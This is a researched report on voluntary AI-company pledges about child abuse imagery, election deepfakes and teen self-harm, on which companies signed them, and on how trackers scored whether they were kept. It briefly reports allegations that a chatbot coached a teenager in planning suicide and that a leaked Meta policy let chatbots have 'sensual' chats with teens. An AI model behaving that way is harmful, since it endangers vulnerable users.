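# Voluntary AI and platform safety pledges on child safety, elections and self-harm, and whether companies kept them

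## Which pledges were made, by whom and when

A voluntary commitment, or pledge, is a company's public promise to act on a harm when no law requires it to. Since 2023, developers of generative AI (software that produces text, images, audio or video on request) and the platforms where people share its output have made many pledges. Three harms recur in them: AI-generated sexual abuse images of children, fake recordings and pictures meant to deceive voters, and chatbot conversations with people at risk of suicide or self-harm. Some pledges are page-long lists of commitments backed by more than twenty companies, while one began as a spokesperson's remark to a reporter.

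### Pledges, laws, usage rules and internal policies

A law binds every company within its scope, and a court or regulator can punish a breach. In early 2024 the US Federal Communications Commission, which regulates telephone calls and broadcasting, confirmed that automated calls using AI-generated voices were illegal. O'Brien and Swenson noted in *Tech giants sign voluntary accord to combat election deepfakes generated with AI* (2024) that the rule did not cover the same audio on social media or in campaign advertisements. Voluntary pledges mostly concern gaps like these in the law.

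Terms of service are rules for users, and they become a pledge only where the company adds what it will do itself. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) cites a usage policy that bars people from using the company's chatbot, Claude, to run deceptive political campaigns or commit voter fraud. Anthropic also pledges action of its own, using automated classifiers to look for violations and a team to investigate coordinated abuse. A company can truthfully announce that it prohibits election deepfakes (convincing AI fakes of real people) without promising to do anything to catch them, and readers can easily mistake that ban for a pledge.

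A pledge is public, so anyone can compare it with what the company does. An internal policy tells employees what to do, and outsiders may never read it. In August 2025 the public learned of notes in an internal Meta document only because Reuters had obtained a leaked copy. The notes suggested that the company's chatbots could have "sensual" chats with teenagers. Meta called the notes erroneous and inconsistent with its policies, according to the BBC's *Meta to stop its AI chatbots from talking to teens about suicide*.

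Governments use pledges mainly because legislation is slow. When eight more companies joined the US administration's commitments in September 2023, the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) described them as "an important bridge to government action". For elections, at least, the wait for that action has been long. In a March 2026 letter, published in the Office of Senator Mark Warner's *Warner Pushes Tech Companies to Take Action Against Deepfakes, Maliciously Manipulated Media* (2026), Warner still called voluntary efforts "no substitute for comprehensive federal legislation", but also some of the only meaningful interventions available before that year's midterms.

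Companies have their own reasons for making pledges. Michigan Public's *Tech giants pledge action against deceptive AI in elections* (2024) described firms responding to pressure over misuse of their products while pushing ahead with more powerful ones; OpenAI launched a tool for making realistic video the day before the elections pledge of February 2024. Rachel Orey of the Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank, told O'Brien and Swenson that the companies also have a real interest in keeping their tools out of election fraud. A pledge also leaves a company free to decide how to carry it out. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said the elections text was not meant "to impose a straitjacket on everybody". O'Brien and Swenson thought that its vagueness and lack of binding requirements had probably helped to win over such a varied group of firms. That seems right,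 and these features are also the main difficulty in checking whether the firms kept the pledge.

### The pledges in date order

On 21 July 2023 seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made the first set of commitments, which the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) grouped under safety, security and trust. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI followed on 12 September. The full text, in the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*, has eight points, two of which introduced terms that later pledges rely on, red teaming and provenance data. Red teaming means deliberately trying to make a system produce harmful output to find its weaknesses. Provenance data is metadata or a watermark that records how a piece of media was made. The main metadata standard is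 C2PA, named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, while Google's SynthID is an invisible watermark in the media itself. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) explains that a company might want both because metadata can hold more information, while a watermark can survive a screenshot.

Where the 2023 text mentions particular models, it covers only those more powerful overall than the company's current best. The companies intended it to lapse once regulations covered substantially the same issues. It mentions "protecting children" once, in a list of things to which companies commit "generally", and does not mention elections or suicide; specific promises on these subjects came later.

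Technology executives presented the Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections (the elections accord) at the Munich Security Conference on 16 February 2024. Twenty companies signed at the launch and seven more joined later. The Munich Security Conference's *A Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections* names all 27 signatories. They include the social media companies LinkedIn, Meta, Snap, TikTok and X; the AI developers Anthropic, ElevenLabs, Inflection AI, LG AI Research, OpenAI and Stability AI; and the security firms Gen, McAfee and Trend Micro. The other thirteen are Adobe, Amazon, Arm, GitHub, Google, IBM, Intuit, Microsoft, NetApp, Nota, TrueMedia, Truepic and Zefr. GitHub and LinkedIn belong to Microsoft, so slightly fewer than 27 independent decisions to sign were made. Midjourney, the maker of a popular image generator, did not sign. The eight commitments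 cover AI-generated audio, video and images that deceptively imitate candidates or election officials, or that misinform people about when, where and how to vote. The signatories pledged to act only "through 2024", according to the AI Elections Accord's *The Commitments*.

On 23 April 2024 nine companies adopted the Safety by Design principles, which aim to keep generative AI from producing or spreading child sexual abuse material (CSAM). CSAM means images, video or other material that depicts the sexual abuse or exploitation of a child. US law already requires online services to report CSAM they become aware of to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), a nonprofit that passes reports to the police, but it does not require them to search for it. The principles came from Thorn, a nonprofit that builds technology against child sexual abuse, and All Tech Is Human, which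 works on responsible technology. Thorn (2024) listed Anthropic, Civitai, Google, Meta, Metaphysic, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Stability AI as the first signatories, all of which also agreed to release progress updates. By March 2025 Thorn (2025) counted eleven, with Amazon and the image-generation company Invoke added. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and Inflection contributed to the founding paper but are not on the list of signatories.

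A narrower pledge followed on 12 September 2024, covering CSAM and non-consensual sexual images of adults. Adobe, Anthropic, Cohere, Microsoft and OpenAI promised to source training data responsibly, stress-test their models and remove nude images from training data "when appropriate" (White House, 2024). Common Crawl, which supplies web data for training, made only the promise about sourcing.

The table shows the companies that joined at least two of these four shared pledges. Only Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI joined all of them.

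| Company | White House, 2023 | Elections accord, 2024 | Safety by Design, 2024 | Image-based sexual abuse, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adobe | September | Yes | No | Yes |
| Amazon | July | Yes | Joined later | No |
| Anthropic | July | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cohere | September | No | No | Yes |
| Google | July | Yes | Yes | No |
| IBM | September | Yes | No | No |
| Inflection | July | Yes | No | No |
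| Meta | July | Yes | Yes | No |
| Microsoft | July | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | July | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Stability AI | September | Yes | Yes | No |

Companies made their self-harm pledges individually. On 29 August 2025 a Meta spokesperson told the news site TechCrunch that the company would train its chatbots to stop engaging with teenagers on suicide, self-harm and disordered eating. Meta described these changes as interim, according to Zeff's *Meta updates chatbot rules to avoid inappropriate topics with teen users* (2025). In *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025), dated 2 September, OpenAI promised parental controls within a month and previewed 120 days of further work on users in distress. Two weeks later, in *Building towards age prediction* (2025), it set out plans for age-prediction software, which estimates from a user's behaviour whether the account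 belongs to a minor.

Companies published separate statements for the US midterm elections of November 2026. Meta's came first, on 19 February, and mostly concerned its platforms and political advertising. Meta (2026) gave details on labels for AI content. Anthropic published its statement on 24 April and OpenAI on 27 May. Google followed on 9 September with *How we're supporting the 2026 U.S. midterm elections*, by its vice president for trust and safety (Richardson, 2026). Microsoft, a founding signatory of the accord, did not appear to have updated its election commitments by 10 June, when *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms* (Bernard, 2026) compared companies' plans.

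On 18 August 2026, three weeks before Google's statement, OpenAI made a further promise about teenagers. In *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), it promised a version of the chatbot with stronger default protections and more controls for parents. Users will be placed in this version automatically if they give an age between 13 and 17 or if the company's software estimates that they are under 18.

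### Shared texts, single promises and promises under pressure

The elections accord had to suit companies as different as Arm, which designs chips, ElevenLabs, which clones voices, and TikTok, which distributes video. Its commitment to seek to detect deceptive content "on their platforms" requires a lot of TikTok and almost nothing of Arm. Judging whether the signatories kept the accord therefore means asking what each commitment could have required of each company. Warner wrote to every signatory in May 2024 for much the same reason, demanding specific answers about what each was doing.

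A company's promise about its own product can be far more exact. OpenAI set a deadline for its parental controls and listed their functions, so outsiders could check whether they had arrived. But a company can also revise such a promise at will, because it alone wrote it. Meta added to its midterm statement on 1 June 2026, and OpenAI added to its own on 20 October, two weeks before the vote. Both companies dated their changes, but it is still prudent to save a copy of the original.

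Companies make some pledges under pressure from a lawsuit or a legislator. Value the Markets' *OpenAI and Meta say they're fixing AI chatbots* recounts that OpenAI's announcement of September 2025 came a week after the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued the company, alleging that ChatGPT had coached their son in planning his suicide. Meta's came two weeks after a US senator opened an investigation into the company over the leaked document. The timing alone does not prove that this pressure caused the pledges. OpenAI wrote that the work was already under way, and the BBC noted that it had announced some changes before the suit. But both companies' pledges concerned products that teenagers were already using. Andy Burrows, head of the Molly Rose Foundation, a British suicide-prevention charity, objected to this, arguing that safety testing belongs before release, "not retrospectively when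 harm has taken place".

A pledge that looks spontaneous can also be a response to pressure. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google published their midterm statements after receiving Warner's letter of 16 March 2026, whereas Meta had already published its own by that date. Pressure does not make a pledge more or less binding, but a company that makes one during a scandal has less reason to keep to it once attention moves on.

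### What it means to keep a pledge

A company follows through on a pledge if the measure it promised exists, works and is kept up.

OpenAI, for example, promised to notify parents when its system detects that a teenager is in acute distress. The measure exists if a parent can link the accounts and turn on notifications. It works if parents are notified when a teenager writes something alarming, and false alarms are rare enough that they keep reading the notifications. It is maintained if all this is still true a year later, after the company has replaced the underlying model several times. A company can introduce a measure that doesn't work or that it fails to maintain. If a pledge has an end date, as the elections accord does, dropping a measure after that date may not break the pledge.

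The answers come from three kinds of evidence. One is the self-report, a company's own account of what it has done, which nobody else has checked. A respected third party may publish it. For one of its Safety by Design progress reports, Thorn (2025) surveyed each company and held follow-up interviews with some, but the information still came from the companies. A self-report can also contain detailed test results. Anthropic tested Claude for the midterms with 300 harmful election requests and 300 legitimate ones, which is a sensible design, but the published scores are still self-reported.

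In an independent test, outsiders try the product with only the access an ordinary user has. *Testimony of Robbie Torney* (Torney, 2025) describes how Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that rates media for families, worked with a Stanford laboratory to test chatbots on subjects including self-harm and eating disorders, using accounts modelled on those of teenagers. Testers can find failures that the company has not mentioned or does not know about, but they cannot see what is in the training data or how many users a safeguard has reached.

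To verify that a company kept a pledge, an outsider needs an audit, which is an examination with access to internal records or systems, against criteria stated in advance. Some of the pledges come close to requiring one, but none does. Associated Press' *White House sets AI safeguard agreements* (2023) described some of the first commitments as calling for third-party oversight, but the commitments themselves call only for red teaming that draws on independent experts, and don't specify who picks those experts or what they may see. The Safety by Design signatories promised progress updates. The accord's signatories promised the public "transparency" about how they address deceptive content, though the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, complained that the accord gave no way to gauge their progress. A company could keep either promise without opening its records to an auditor.

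## Turning a pledge into claims that can be checked

The commitments that companies made to the White House in 2023 include "protecting children". That phrase is too vague to score, so an assessor first has to turn it into specific questions. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) did this in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* to score 16 companies, the fifteen from 2023 and Apple, which joined in July 2024. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each built on words copied from the text. A company earned a point if its own published documents showed that it had done what those words describe. Otherwise it got zero, which can mean either that it did nothing or that it did the work and published nothing about it.

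Copying a pledge's wording stops an assessor from inventing promises, but if the wording is vague, the indicator will be too. One of the 30 indicators is whether the company takes steps to protect children, and almost any step would earn a yes. The Brennan Center (2025) went further beyond the wording when it scored the elections accord. Under the promise of public transparency, its scoring sheets list model cards, which describe a model's abilities and limits, and figures on removed content. The accord mentions neither. Removal figures would be useful to voters, but a company could fairly answer that it never promised them. An assessor who wants such extras should list them separately from the pledge's own terms, so that readers can see which failures are broken promises.

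### Save the exact text

On 1 August 2026, OpenAI's help page *Parental controls in ChatGPT* described safety notifications as on by default once a parent and a teenager linked their accounts, with no mention of a waiting period. Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute then ran tests in which more than a dozen newly linked accounts produced no alerts. According to the institute's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), OpenAI responded to a draft of the findings by telling the testers that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts can go out. OpenAI then updated the help page, which by 28 October was titled *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT* and gave the wait as "up to a few hours". Anyone who reads only the newer version will think the testers ignored a published condition. The listed default for using teenagers' conversations to improve OpenAI's models also changed between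 the two versions, from off to on.

An assessor should keep a copy of every version of a pledge, recording when it was published and when the copy was saved, and should identify the fullest version. For example, the AI Elections Accord website lists only the eight commitments, while the signed text from the Munich Security Conference also excludes research models and models meant mainly for business customers from them.

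Companies that joined the same pledge at different times may have signed different texts. Wang and colleagues point out that the White House commitments of July 2023 covered models more powerful than any the industry had released, while the September version covered models more powerful than the company's own best. Under the July wording, a company trailing the leaders could keep releasing models without the commitments ever applying to them.

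### Separate the acts and mark their scope

One sentence in a pledge can contain several promises. Thorn's Safety by Design principle on training data commits companies to avoid data with a known risk of containing CSAM, to detect and remove any CSAM they find, to report confirmed material to the authorities, and to address the risk of training on images of children alongside adult sexual content. A company might do the first three and neglect the last, which is the hardest to see from outside, and a single grade for the whole principle would hide that.

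For each act, the assessor then notes which companies it binds, which products it covers and when it must be done. Invoke joined the Safety by Design principles in July 2024, so its conduct before then can't be judged against them. The elections accord covers large public platforms and openly released models, so a deceptive video made with a tool sold mainly to businesses would not show that the tool's maker had broken the accord. Unlike the accord, the Safety by Design principles set no date for any of their measures, so a company that has not yet built one can always say it is still working on it.

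### Mark the words that weaken the promise

One way to test a pledge is to work out the least a company could do and still truthfully say it had kept its word. A company can keep a promise to "consider" something by holding one meeting and then refusing. Signatories to the elections accord commit to "exploring pathways" to share their best tools, and a single phone call could count as exploring. They also commit to "continuing to engage" with civil society and academics, which a company that already attends a few conferences can do without changing anything.

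A commitment to "supporting" something is nearly as easy to meet, because membership of an industry body counts as support. Arm, the chip designer, told Senator Warner that it was a founding member of the Cybersecurity Tech Accord of 2018. The Brennan Center counted this and Arm's membership of C2PA towards marks of "partially met" on two commitments, although it noted that Arm gave little detail of its own part in the work. The 2018 membership may well be valuable, but it began six years before the elections accord, so it cannot show that signing the accord led Arm to do anything.

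Other qualifiers limit when a promise applies. Meta adopted the Safety by Design principles "to be applied as appropriate", which qualifies the entire list and leaves Meta to decide what is appropriate. Meta's version also has a bracketed note after the promise to remove "nudifying" services and models built to make CSAM. The note, which does not appear in Thorn's announcement, limits that principle to search engines and public providers of other companies' models. Read literally, it could exempt social networks, including Meta's own.

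Some hedges make a pledge more accurate. The accord's signatories committed to "seeking to detect" deceptive content because no detector catches everything, so a promise to detect it all would have been false. An assessor can still check whether a company tried. The Brennan Center's *How Tech Companies Performed on Their Promises to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) scored companies more strictly where the accord used binding language, such as "by sharing best practices", and more leniently where it offered examples introduced by "this might include".

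### Decide on the evidence before looking for it

If nobody defines failure beforehand, the company and its critics will argue about it afterwards. *Not safe for kids* (Fried, 2026) reported two such arguments over ChatGPT for Teens.

One dispute concerned Study Hours, a schedule during which new chats open in a tutoring mode. The testers counted it as a failure that teenagers could easily leave the mode, and OpenAI replied that it had designed the feature that way. OpenAI's launch announcement had promised times when the mode is "on by default", so the company is right on the wording. The other dispute was about age. Testers using accounts registered to adults repeatedly told the chatbot that they were 13, and it never moved them to the teenage version. OpenAI answered that it deliberately relies on several signals and may take up to two weeks to decide. But the testers are right on the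 wording here, because OpenAI had announced that users would be moved if "they state their age is between 13 and 17", without adding that they had to do so at registration.

On the day of the launch, Torney and Radesky's *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* listed the evidence they wanted before trusting the product. They asked how quickly alerts reach parents, how often the system fails to send one when it should, and how many families have linked their accounts. This was the right time to ask, but they did not specify how slow an alert would have to be to count as too slow. A complete indicator defines which results pass, which fail and which are inconclusive.

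### Specimen: transparency under the elections accord

The signatories promised "providing transparency to the public" about how they address deceptive AI election content. Three examples follow: publishing policies, giving updates on provenance research, and informing the public about other actions. Because "for instance" introduces them, a company that skipped one has not broken its promise. A company that published nothing on the subject has. The promise binds each signatory for its covered products from the day it signed until the end of 2024, which gives these indicators:

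1. Did the company publish a policy explaining what it does about deceptive AI election content? An outsider can check this with archived copies of its website. A general ban on misinformation, with nothing about enforcement, would be a partial pass.
2. Did it tell the public about at least one specific action taken after signing? An outsider can check this too, and should look for a date.
3. Did the company do what it described? This takes an audit, since an outsider cannot see how staff handled the content that users reported.

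The promise concerns only transparency, so a company could pass the first two by openly describing a feeble policy.

### Specimen: "considering incorporating watermarking"

In the Safety by Design clause on provenance, companies promise to develop "state of the art media provenance or detection solutions" for their image and video tools. They also promise to deploy solutions against deliberate misuse, "such as considering incorporating watermarking" or similar invisible signals, "as technically feasible".

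The watermark has almost vanished under the qualifications. It is only an example, the company need only consider it, and the company judges what is feasible. An assessor might be tempted to discard the whole clause, but that would be a mistake, because "develop" and "deploy" are firm verbs. The indicators should rest on them:

1. Do the company's image and video tools have a provenance or detection system? An outsider can generate a harmless picture, of a landscape for instance, and inspect the file for C2PA metadata or run it through the company's public detector if there is one. Finding a signal settles the question. Finding none does not, because the picture may contain a watermark that only the company can read.
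2. Does the signal survive a screenshot, cropping or compression? An outsider can test this wherever a public detector exists. It matters because people who make abuse images have every reason to strip the label off.
3. If the company decided against watermarking, did it explain why in its progress reports? An outsider can read these, and the signatories did agree to document their progress. The clause itself requires no explanation, so silence here is a gap in the reporting and not a breach.
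4. Did the company consider watermarking? Only internal records could answer this, and the answer would be worth very little.

None of these tests involves trying to produce illegal material.

### Specimen: alerts to parents

OpenAI has worded its promise to notify parents in several ways. OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025) stated that if reviewers found a teenager to be in acute distress, "we will contact parents" through three channels at once, unless the parents had opted out. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* (2026) mentioned notifications in "certain high-risk situations". The August announcement promised them in "limited high-risk situations" and added alerts about eating disorders. Both later versions were weaker commitments than the 2025 one, but OpenAI had not withdrawn the earlier sentence. It was still in the German site's copy of the 2025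 post, OpenAI's *Einführung von Kindersicherungen* (2025), after an update on 13 July 2026. An assessor can reasonably hold the company to it where a teenager is in acute distress.

The promise covers only families with linked accounts, and a teenager can unlink at any time, although the parent then receives a notice. According to the help page as of 30 November, OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT*, alerts about eating disorders apply to ordinary chats but not to Work or Codex, the parts of ChatGPT that can carry out tasks and run code. The word that does most to weaken the promise is "limited". Without a published list of the situations that count, a company can describe any missed alert as falling outside them. The tests therefore need cases that nobody could dispute:

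1. Can a parent link accounts, and are the alerts on by default? Any two people with test accounts can find out in minutes.
2. When a teenager's account contains an explicit statement of suicidal intent, does the parent receive an alert within an hour? An outsider can test this. The hour comes from the Youth AI Safety Institute, which reported it as OpenAI's own target.
3. Does the same happen in an ordinary chat about serious disordered eating? An outsider can test this in the same way.
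4. What share of real emergencies lead to an alert, and how many alerts are false alarms? Only OpenAI or an auditor with access to its records can answer.

For the second and third indicators, the assessor should link the accounts at least a day ahead and record the time. ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026) quoted OpenAI's main objection to the Institute's findings, which was that most of the testing may have finished before the parental controls were fully active. The Institute replied that some of its accounts had been linked for more than three hours. Waiting a day would have avoided this dispute. The assessor should also run many trials, because OpenAI has warned that the system may not identify every concern. One missed alert therefore proves little, but repeated misses across many accounts would show that the measure does not work.

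### When "not applicable" is a fair mark

The Brennan Center gave "not applicable" where a company's products could not reasonably have allowed it to fulfil a commitment, and Arm received this mark on four of the eight. The mark is plainly fair for the commitments on detecting and handling deceptive content, because Arm does not host users' videos and so could not be expected to have rules on election deepfakes. It is less convincing for transparency, because the accord's own examples include updates on provenance research, and Arm could have told the public about its work in that field, as it had told both Warner and the Brennan Center.

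The Brennan Center also accepted "not applicable" whenever a company stated that a commitment did not apply to it. Companies can abuse this. Suppose a company meets three of eight commitments, a score of 38%. If it gets four of its five failures marked "not applicable", its score rises to three out of four, or 75%, without it doing anything more. Wang and colleagues made the opposite mistake. They scored every company on every indicator, including those on protecting model weights (the files that make up a trained model), even though they thought this commitment inappropriate for companies that mostly do not develop models.

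A stricter rule would allow "not applicable" only when a company has no product or activity through which it could carry out the commitment. The assessor should decide this from the list of products, record the reason, publish the number of exemptions next to the score, and review the decision when the company launches something new. Companies that could not reply need a different label. The Brennan Center also used "not applicable" for TrueMedia because the organisation had closed in January 2025, but the closure does not affect whether the commitments applied to it in 2024.

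### The case for flexible wording

Companies have good reasons not to write pledges like contracts. Their products differ, and a measure that suits a closed chatbot may be impossible for a model that anyone can download and alter. Thorn's paper behind the Safety by Design principles suggests different measures for companies that develop models, host them or run platforms. Threats also change, so a pledge that named one watermarking method in 2024 might now oblige companies to keep using watermarks that abusers have learned to remove. Wang and colleagues add that voluntary measures let companies try different approaches and pursue goals other than avoiding legal risk.

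These arguments justify freedom over the method. They do much less for "considering", which leaves a company free to do nothing at all.

Publishing the exact phrases that trigger an alert would help a teenager who wanted to avoid one, and publishing a detailed account of how a company blocks abuse images would help people trying to make them. Wang and colleagues accept that security may justify withholding some details about how companies protect their models, but they think companies could probably publish more than they do without harming their finances, reputation or security. The failure rate of alerts is a good candidate for publication, since it doesn't reveal how to avoid them. Where even a summary would be dangerous, the company can show the details to an auditor in confidence.

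## Scoring companies from their own reports: the 2024 elections accord

The easiest evidence to get about a pledge is the company's own writing about it. A tracker is a study that collects such statements from many companies and scores them against a list of indicators. This requires no access to the products and nobody's permission. The scores depend on how much each company chose to write, what the scorers accept as evidence, and how they score an indicator when they find none.

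### A yes-or-no tracker

Wang and colleagues scored the 16 companies that joined the White House commitments on 30 indicators each, for a total of 480 marks. They gathered every company's policies, model documentation, research papers and blog posts, then ran an automated search for each indicator at each company to find anything they had missed. They used nothing published after 31 December 2024. They also excluded press coverage, leaks and outside tests, so each company's score depended on what it chose to publish.

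Two of the four authors separately marked all 480 pairs, justifying each mark with a quotation, and the whole team discussed the pairs on which the two disagreed. The two had agreed on 363 pairs, or 75.6%. Wang and colleagues call this substantial, but it is only about halfway between the 50% expected from coin tosses and perfect agreement. They attribute much of the disagreement to the vague wording of the commitments.

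OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of the 30 points (83%), and Apple scored lowest, with four (13%). The average was 53%, and the companies that joined in July 2023 did better than those that joined later. The average is given as 52% on the proceedings' web page for the paper, 53% in the summary of the preprint, and 54% in the summary of the published paper. These differences most likely arose because the authors corrected individual marks between drafts without updating every sentence. For example, the text of the preprint still gives Microsoft 83%, while its table of marks and the published text both give 73%. The figure to use is 53.3%, which appears in the results section of the published paper and matches the total in the table (256 points out of 480).

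The lowest average was 17%, for protecting model weights. The published results section gives this average as 22.9%, and the difference comes entirely from three points for Palantir. The preprint's table gives Palantir full marks on this commitment, but the text of both versions lists it among 11 companies that scored zero, which matches the 17% figure.

A high average can also mislead. The companies scored highest on watermarking and provenance, at 92%, but half of them make no audio or image models. Wang and colleagues gave those companies the points because they had nothing to watermark. Eleven of the 16 companies earned the point for protecting children. Wang and colleagues gave it to Meta for its partnerships with Thorn and NCMEC, while noting that Meta cannot detect child sexual exploitation where its platforms use end-to-end encryption. They credited any constructive step, whatever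 else a company was doing.

The overall percentage also gives more weight to commitments with more text. Public reporting has seven indicators, while rewards for outsiders who report flaws have two, so a company gains far more from thorough documentation than from a good bounty programme. The weights follow from how many separate phrases the drafters happened to put into each commitment, and nobody at the White House chose them.

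### Eight promises and three chances to report

The Brennan Center's *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) appeared a year after the elections accord and used a finer scale. The accord's signatories had made eight commitments, which in plain terms were to:

1. develop and use technology that reduces the risk of deceptive election content, such as watermarks, signed metadata or software that recognises AI-made media;
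2. assess their AI models for that risk;
3. seek to detect deceptive content on their platforms;
4. deal appropriately with what they find, for instance by labelling it or adding context;
5. share best practices with other companies and explore ways to share tools;
6. be transparent with the public about how they address such content;
7. keep engaging with civil society organisations, academics and other experts;
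8. help the public to recognise and resist AI deception, for instance through media-literacy campaigns.

The signatories had three occasions to report on their commitments. In May 2024 Senator Mark Warner, then chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, asked them what they were doing, although the Brennan Center found that his office did not contact one signatory, Zefr. In September the accord's website published progress updates from the companies that had sent one. On 18 December the Brennan Center emailed all 27 signatories. It set a deadline of "Monday, January 16th", but the 16th was a Thursday, and several companies asked which day it meant. It accepted a late reply from Amazon (2025), which arrived on 28 January.

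The Brennan Center counted 85% of the companies as having given Warner some information, which matches 22 of the 26 he contacted. Only 20 of those 22 wrote to him. CyberScoop's *Tech giants reveal plans to combat AI-fueled election antics* lists 19 of the letters, and ElevenLabs sent another, dated 8 August. The other two companies, GitHub and LinkedIn, got credit because their owner, Microsoft, mentioned them in its letter.

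Participation then fell. Twelve of the 27 companies answered the Brennan Center's email. The center's brief says fewer than half sent an update to the accord's website, but its scoring sheets contain website entries for 14 companies, just over half. The brief is right only if GitHub and LinkedIn count as part of Microsoft. Six companies reported on all three occasions: ElevenLabs, Google, LG AI Research, Microsoft, OpenAI and TikTok.

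### From an answer to a rating

The Brennan Center rated each company's reporting on each of the eight commitments. An answer earned "met" if it covered most of the example actions in the accord and described specific steps. It earned "partially met" if it named broad initiatives but gave few details. A company received "not met" if it had nothing to report on a commitment or had not sent a report. Commitments that did not suit a company's products were marked "not applicable".

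Google's answer on public education in its letter to Warner is one of the answers that the Brennan Center singled out as strong. Google listed the election information panels in its services, a €25 million investment in media-literacy programmes and its support for the Global Fact Check Fund. Anyone can check that the panels exist, and the recipients of the money can confirm that they got it. The details need checking, because the Brennan Center's brief describes the €25 million as a contribution to the fund, while its appendix and scoring sheets treat the two as separate.

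Google's rating fell to "partially met" after its later update for the accord's website mentioned only that it supported media-literacy efforts. There is no sign that Google had cut anything in the meantime, only that it had written less. Conversely, GitHub's rating on dealing with deceptive content rose from "partially met" to "met" after its website entry explained that it removes projects that break its rules and had already acted against some.

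The social media company X, for example, gave a weak answer on detection. Its letter said that its safety teams "remain alert to any attempt to manipulate the platform", but did not describe any detection technology. X still received "partially met", presumably because the letter also mentioned a way to report impersonation and a direct line for election officials. This middle rating is hard to interpret because a company can get it with so little. It could mean that the company has a serious programme but summarised it badly, or that it offers little more than a slogan and a reporting form.

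### What the ratings add up to

Each company's final rating on a commitment is its best from the three occasions. A count of these final ratings in the Brennan Center's scoring sheets gives the following totals for the 27 companies:

| Commitment | Met | Partially met | Not met | Not applicable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Technology | 11 | 8 | 5 | 3 |
| 2. Assessing models | 6 | 4 | 11 | 6 |
| 3. Detecting content | 12 | 9 | 4 | 2 |
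| 4. Dealing with content | 11 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| 5. Sharing with other companies | 9 | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| 6. Transparency | 6 | 8 | 9 | 4 |
| 7. Engaging with experts | 10 | 10 | 7 | 0 |
| 8. Public awareness | 10 | 4 | 13 | 0 |
| All | 75 | 59 | 62 | 20 |

Excluding "not applicable" marks, 38% of the final ratings are "met", 30% are "partially met" and 32% are "not met". Google and OpenAI are rated "met" on all eight commitments, while NetApp and Zefr are rated "not met" on all eight. Assessing models and transparency have the fewest "met" ratings. Public awareness has the most "not met" ratings, which is surprising because media-literacy campaigns are easy to run and publicize. Some of the 13 companies may have thought this commitment was someone else's responsibility. Anthropic, for example, addressed the other seven commitments in its letter to Warner but not this one.

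The Brennan Center also calculated that companies addressed 66.4% of the eight commitments on average, "effectively overlooking 2.5 commitments". An average of 66.4% would leave about 2.7 overlooked, not 2.5, but the difference is too small to matter.

A bigger problem is that the average covers only the reports companies sent, so a company that skipped a report does not lower it. If each missed report counted as addressing nothing, the average would drop to about 40%, based on a recount of the scoring sheets. The standard for "addressed" is also low, since a single vague sentence meets it.

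### Taking the best of three

Using each company's best rating for each commitment raises almost every score. Amazon's letter to Warner earned "met" on three commitments (detecting content, dealing with it and engaging with experts), and its reply to the Brennan Center earned "met" on two others (technology and assessing models). It sent nothing to the accord's website. Amazon therefore finished with five out of eight, although it earned no more than three from any one source and averaged 1.7 across all three, counting the website as zero.

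The table shows how many commitments five of the companies met on each occasion and how they score under each method. If a company sent nothing on an occasion, that occasion counts as zero.

| Company | Letter to Warner | Accord website | Reply to Brennan Center | Average | Best of three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 8 | 7 | 8 | 7.7 | 8 |
| OpenAI | 5 | 5 | 7 | 5.7 | 8 |
| Microsoft | 6 | 4 | 2 | 4.0 | 6 |
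| Amazon | 3 | 0 | 2 | 1.7 | 5 |
| Snap | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1.3 | 4 |

A company's best rating is a fairer measure than its average of whether it has ever given evidence that it kept a commitment. Snap wrote one thorough letter, and averaging would lower its score for not sending the same letter two more times. Microsoft's later reports got lower marks largely because they were updates that did not repeat what Warner already had. The Brennan Center had asked each company for new developments, in an email that linked to the earlier reports it had found.

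Using each company's best rating has drawbacks, though. Any rating involves some luck, so a company that reports three times has more chances to be lucky than one that reports once. The best rating also ignores when a company reported. Amazon's marks for detecting and dealing with content rest on a letter it wrote months before the US election of November 2024, and its later reply covered neither subject. It is unknown whether Amazon kept those measures up until the vote, but its final rating is the same as if it had.

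Two of Amazon's five marks depend on that later reply, which does not mention elections. As evidence that it had assessed its models, Amazon cited tests of its Nova models, including tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. It described those models in January 2025 as "recently announced", but the accord covered deceptive election content through 2024. Tests of whether new models help with weapons are very weak evidence that Amazon had checked whether its older ones could produce a fake candidate, so a mark of "partially met" would have been generous.

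The Brennan Center's request may have encouraged answers like this, because it asked companies that had joined both the White House commitments and the accord to report on both at once. Inflection organized its whole reply under the eight White House headings and never mentioned elections either, yet it received one "met" and six "partially met" scores on the accord. Google spent most of its reply on the White House commitments and, for the accord, mainly referred to its earlier update. An assessor who wants to know about one pledge should ask about it alone and accept only evidence about the harm it covers.

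The Brennan Center published its ratings for each occasion, along with the reason for most of the marks below "met", so anyone can recalculate the scores with a different method, which the final scores alone would not allow.

### Silence and inaction

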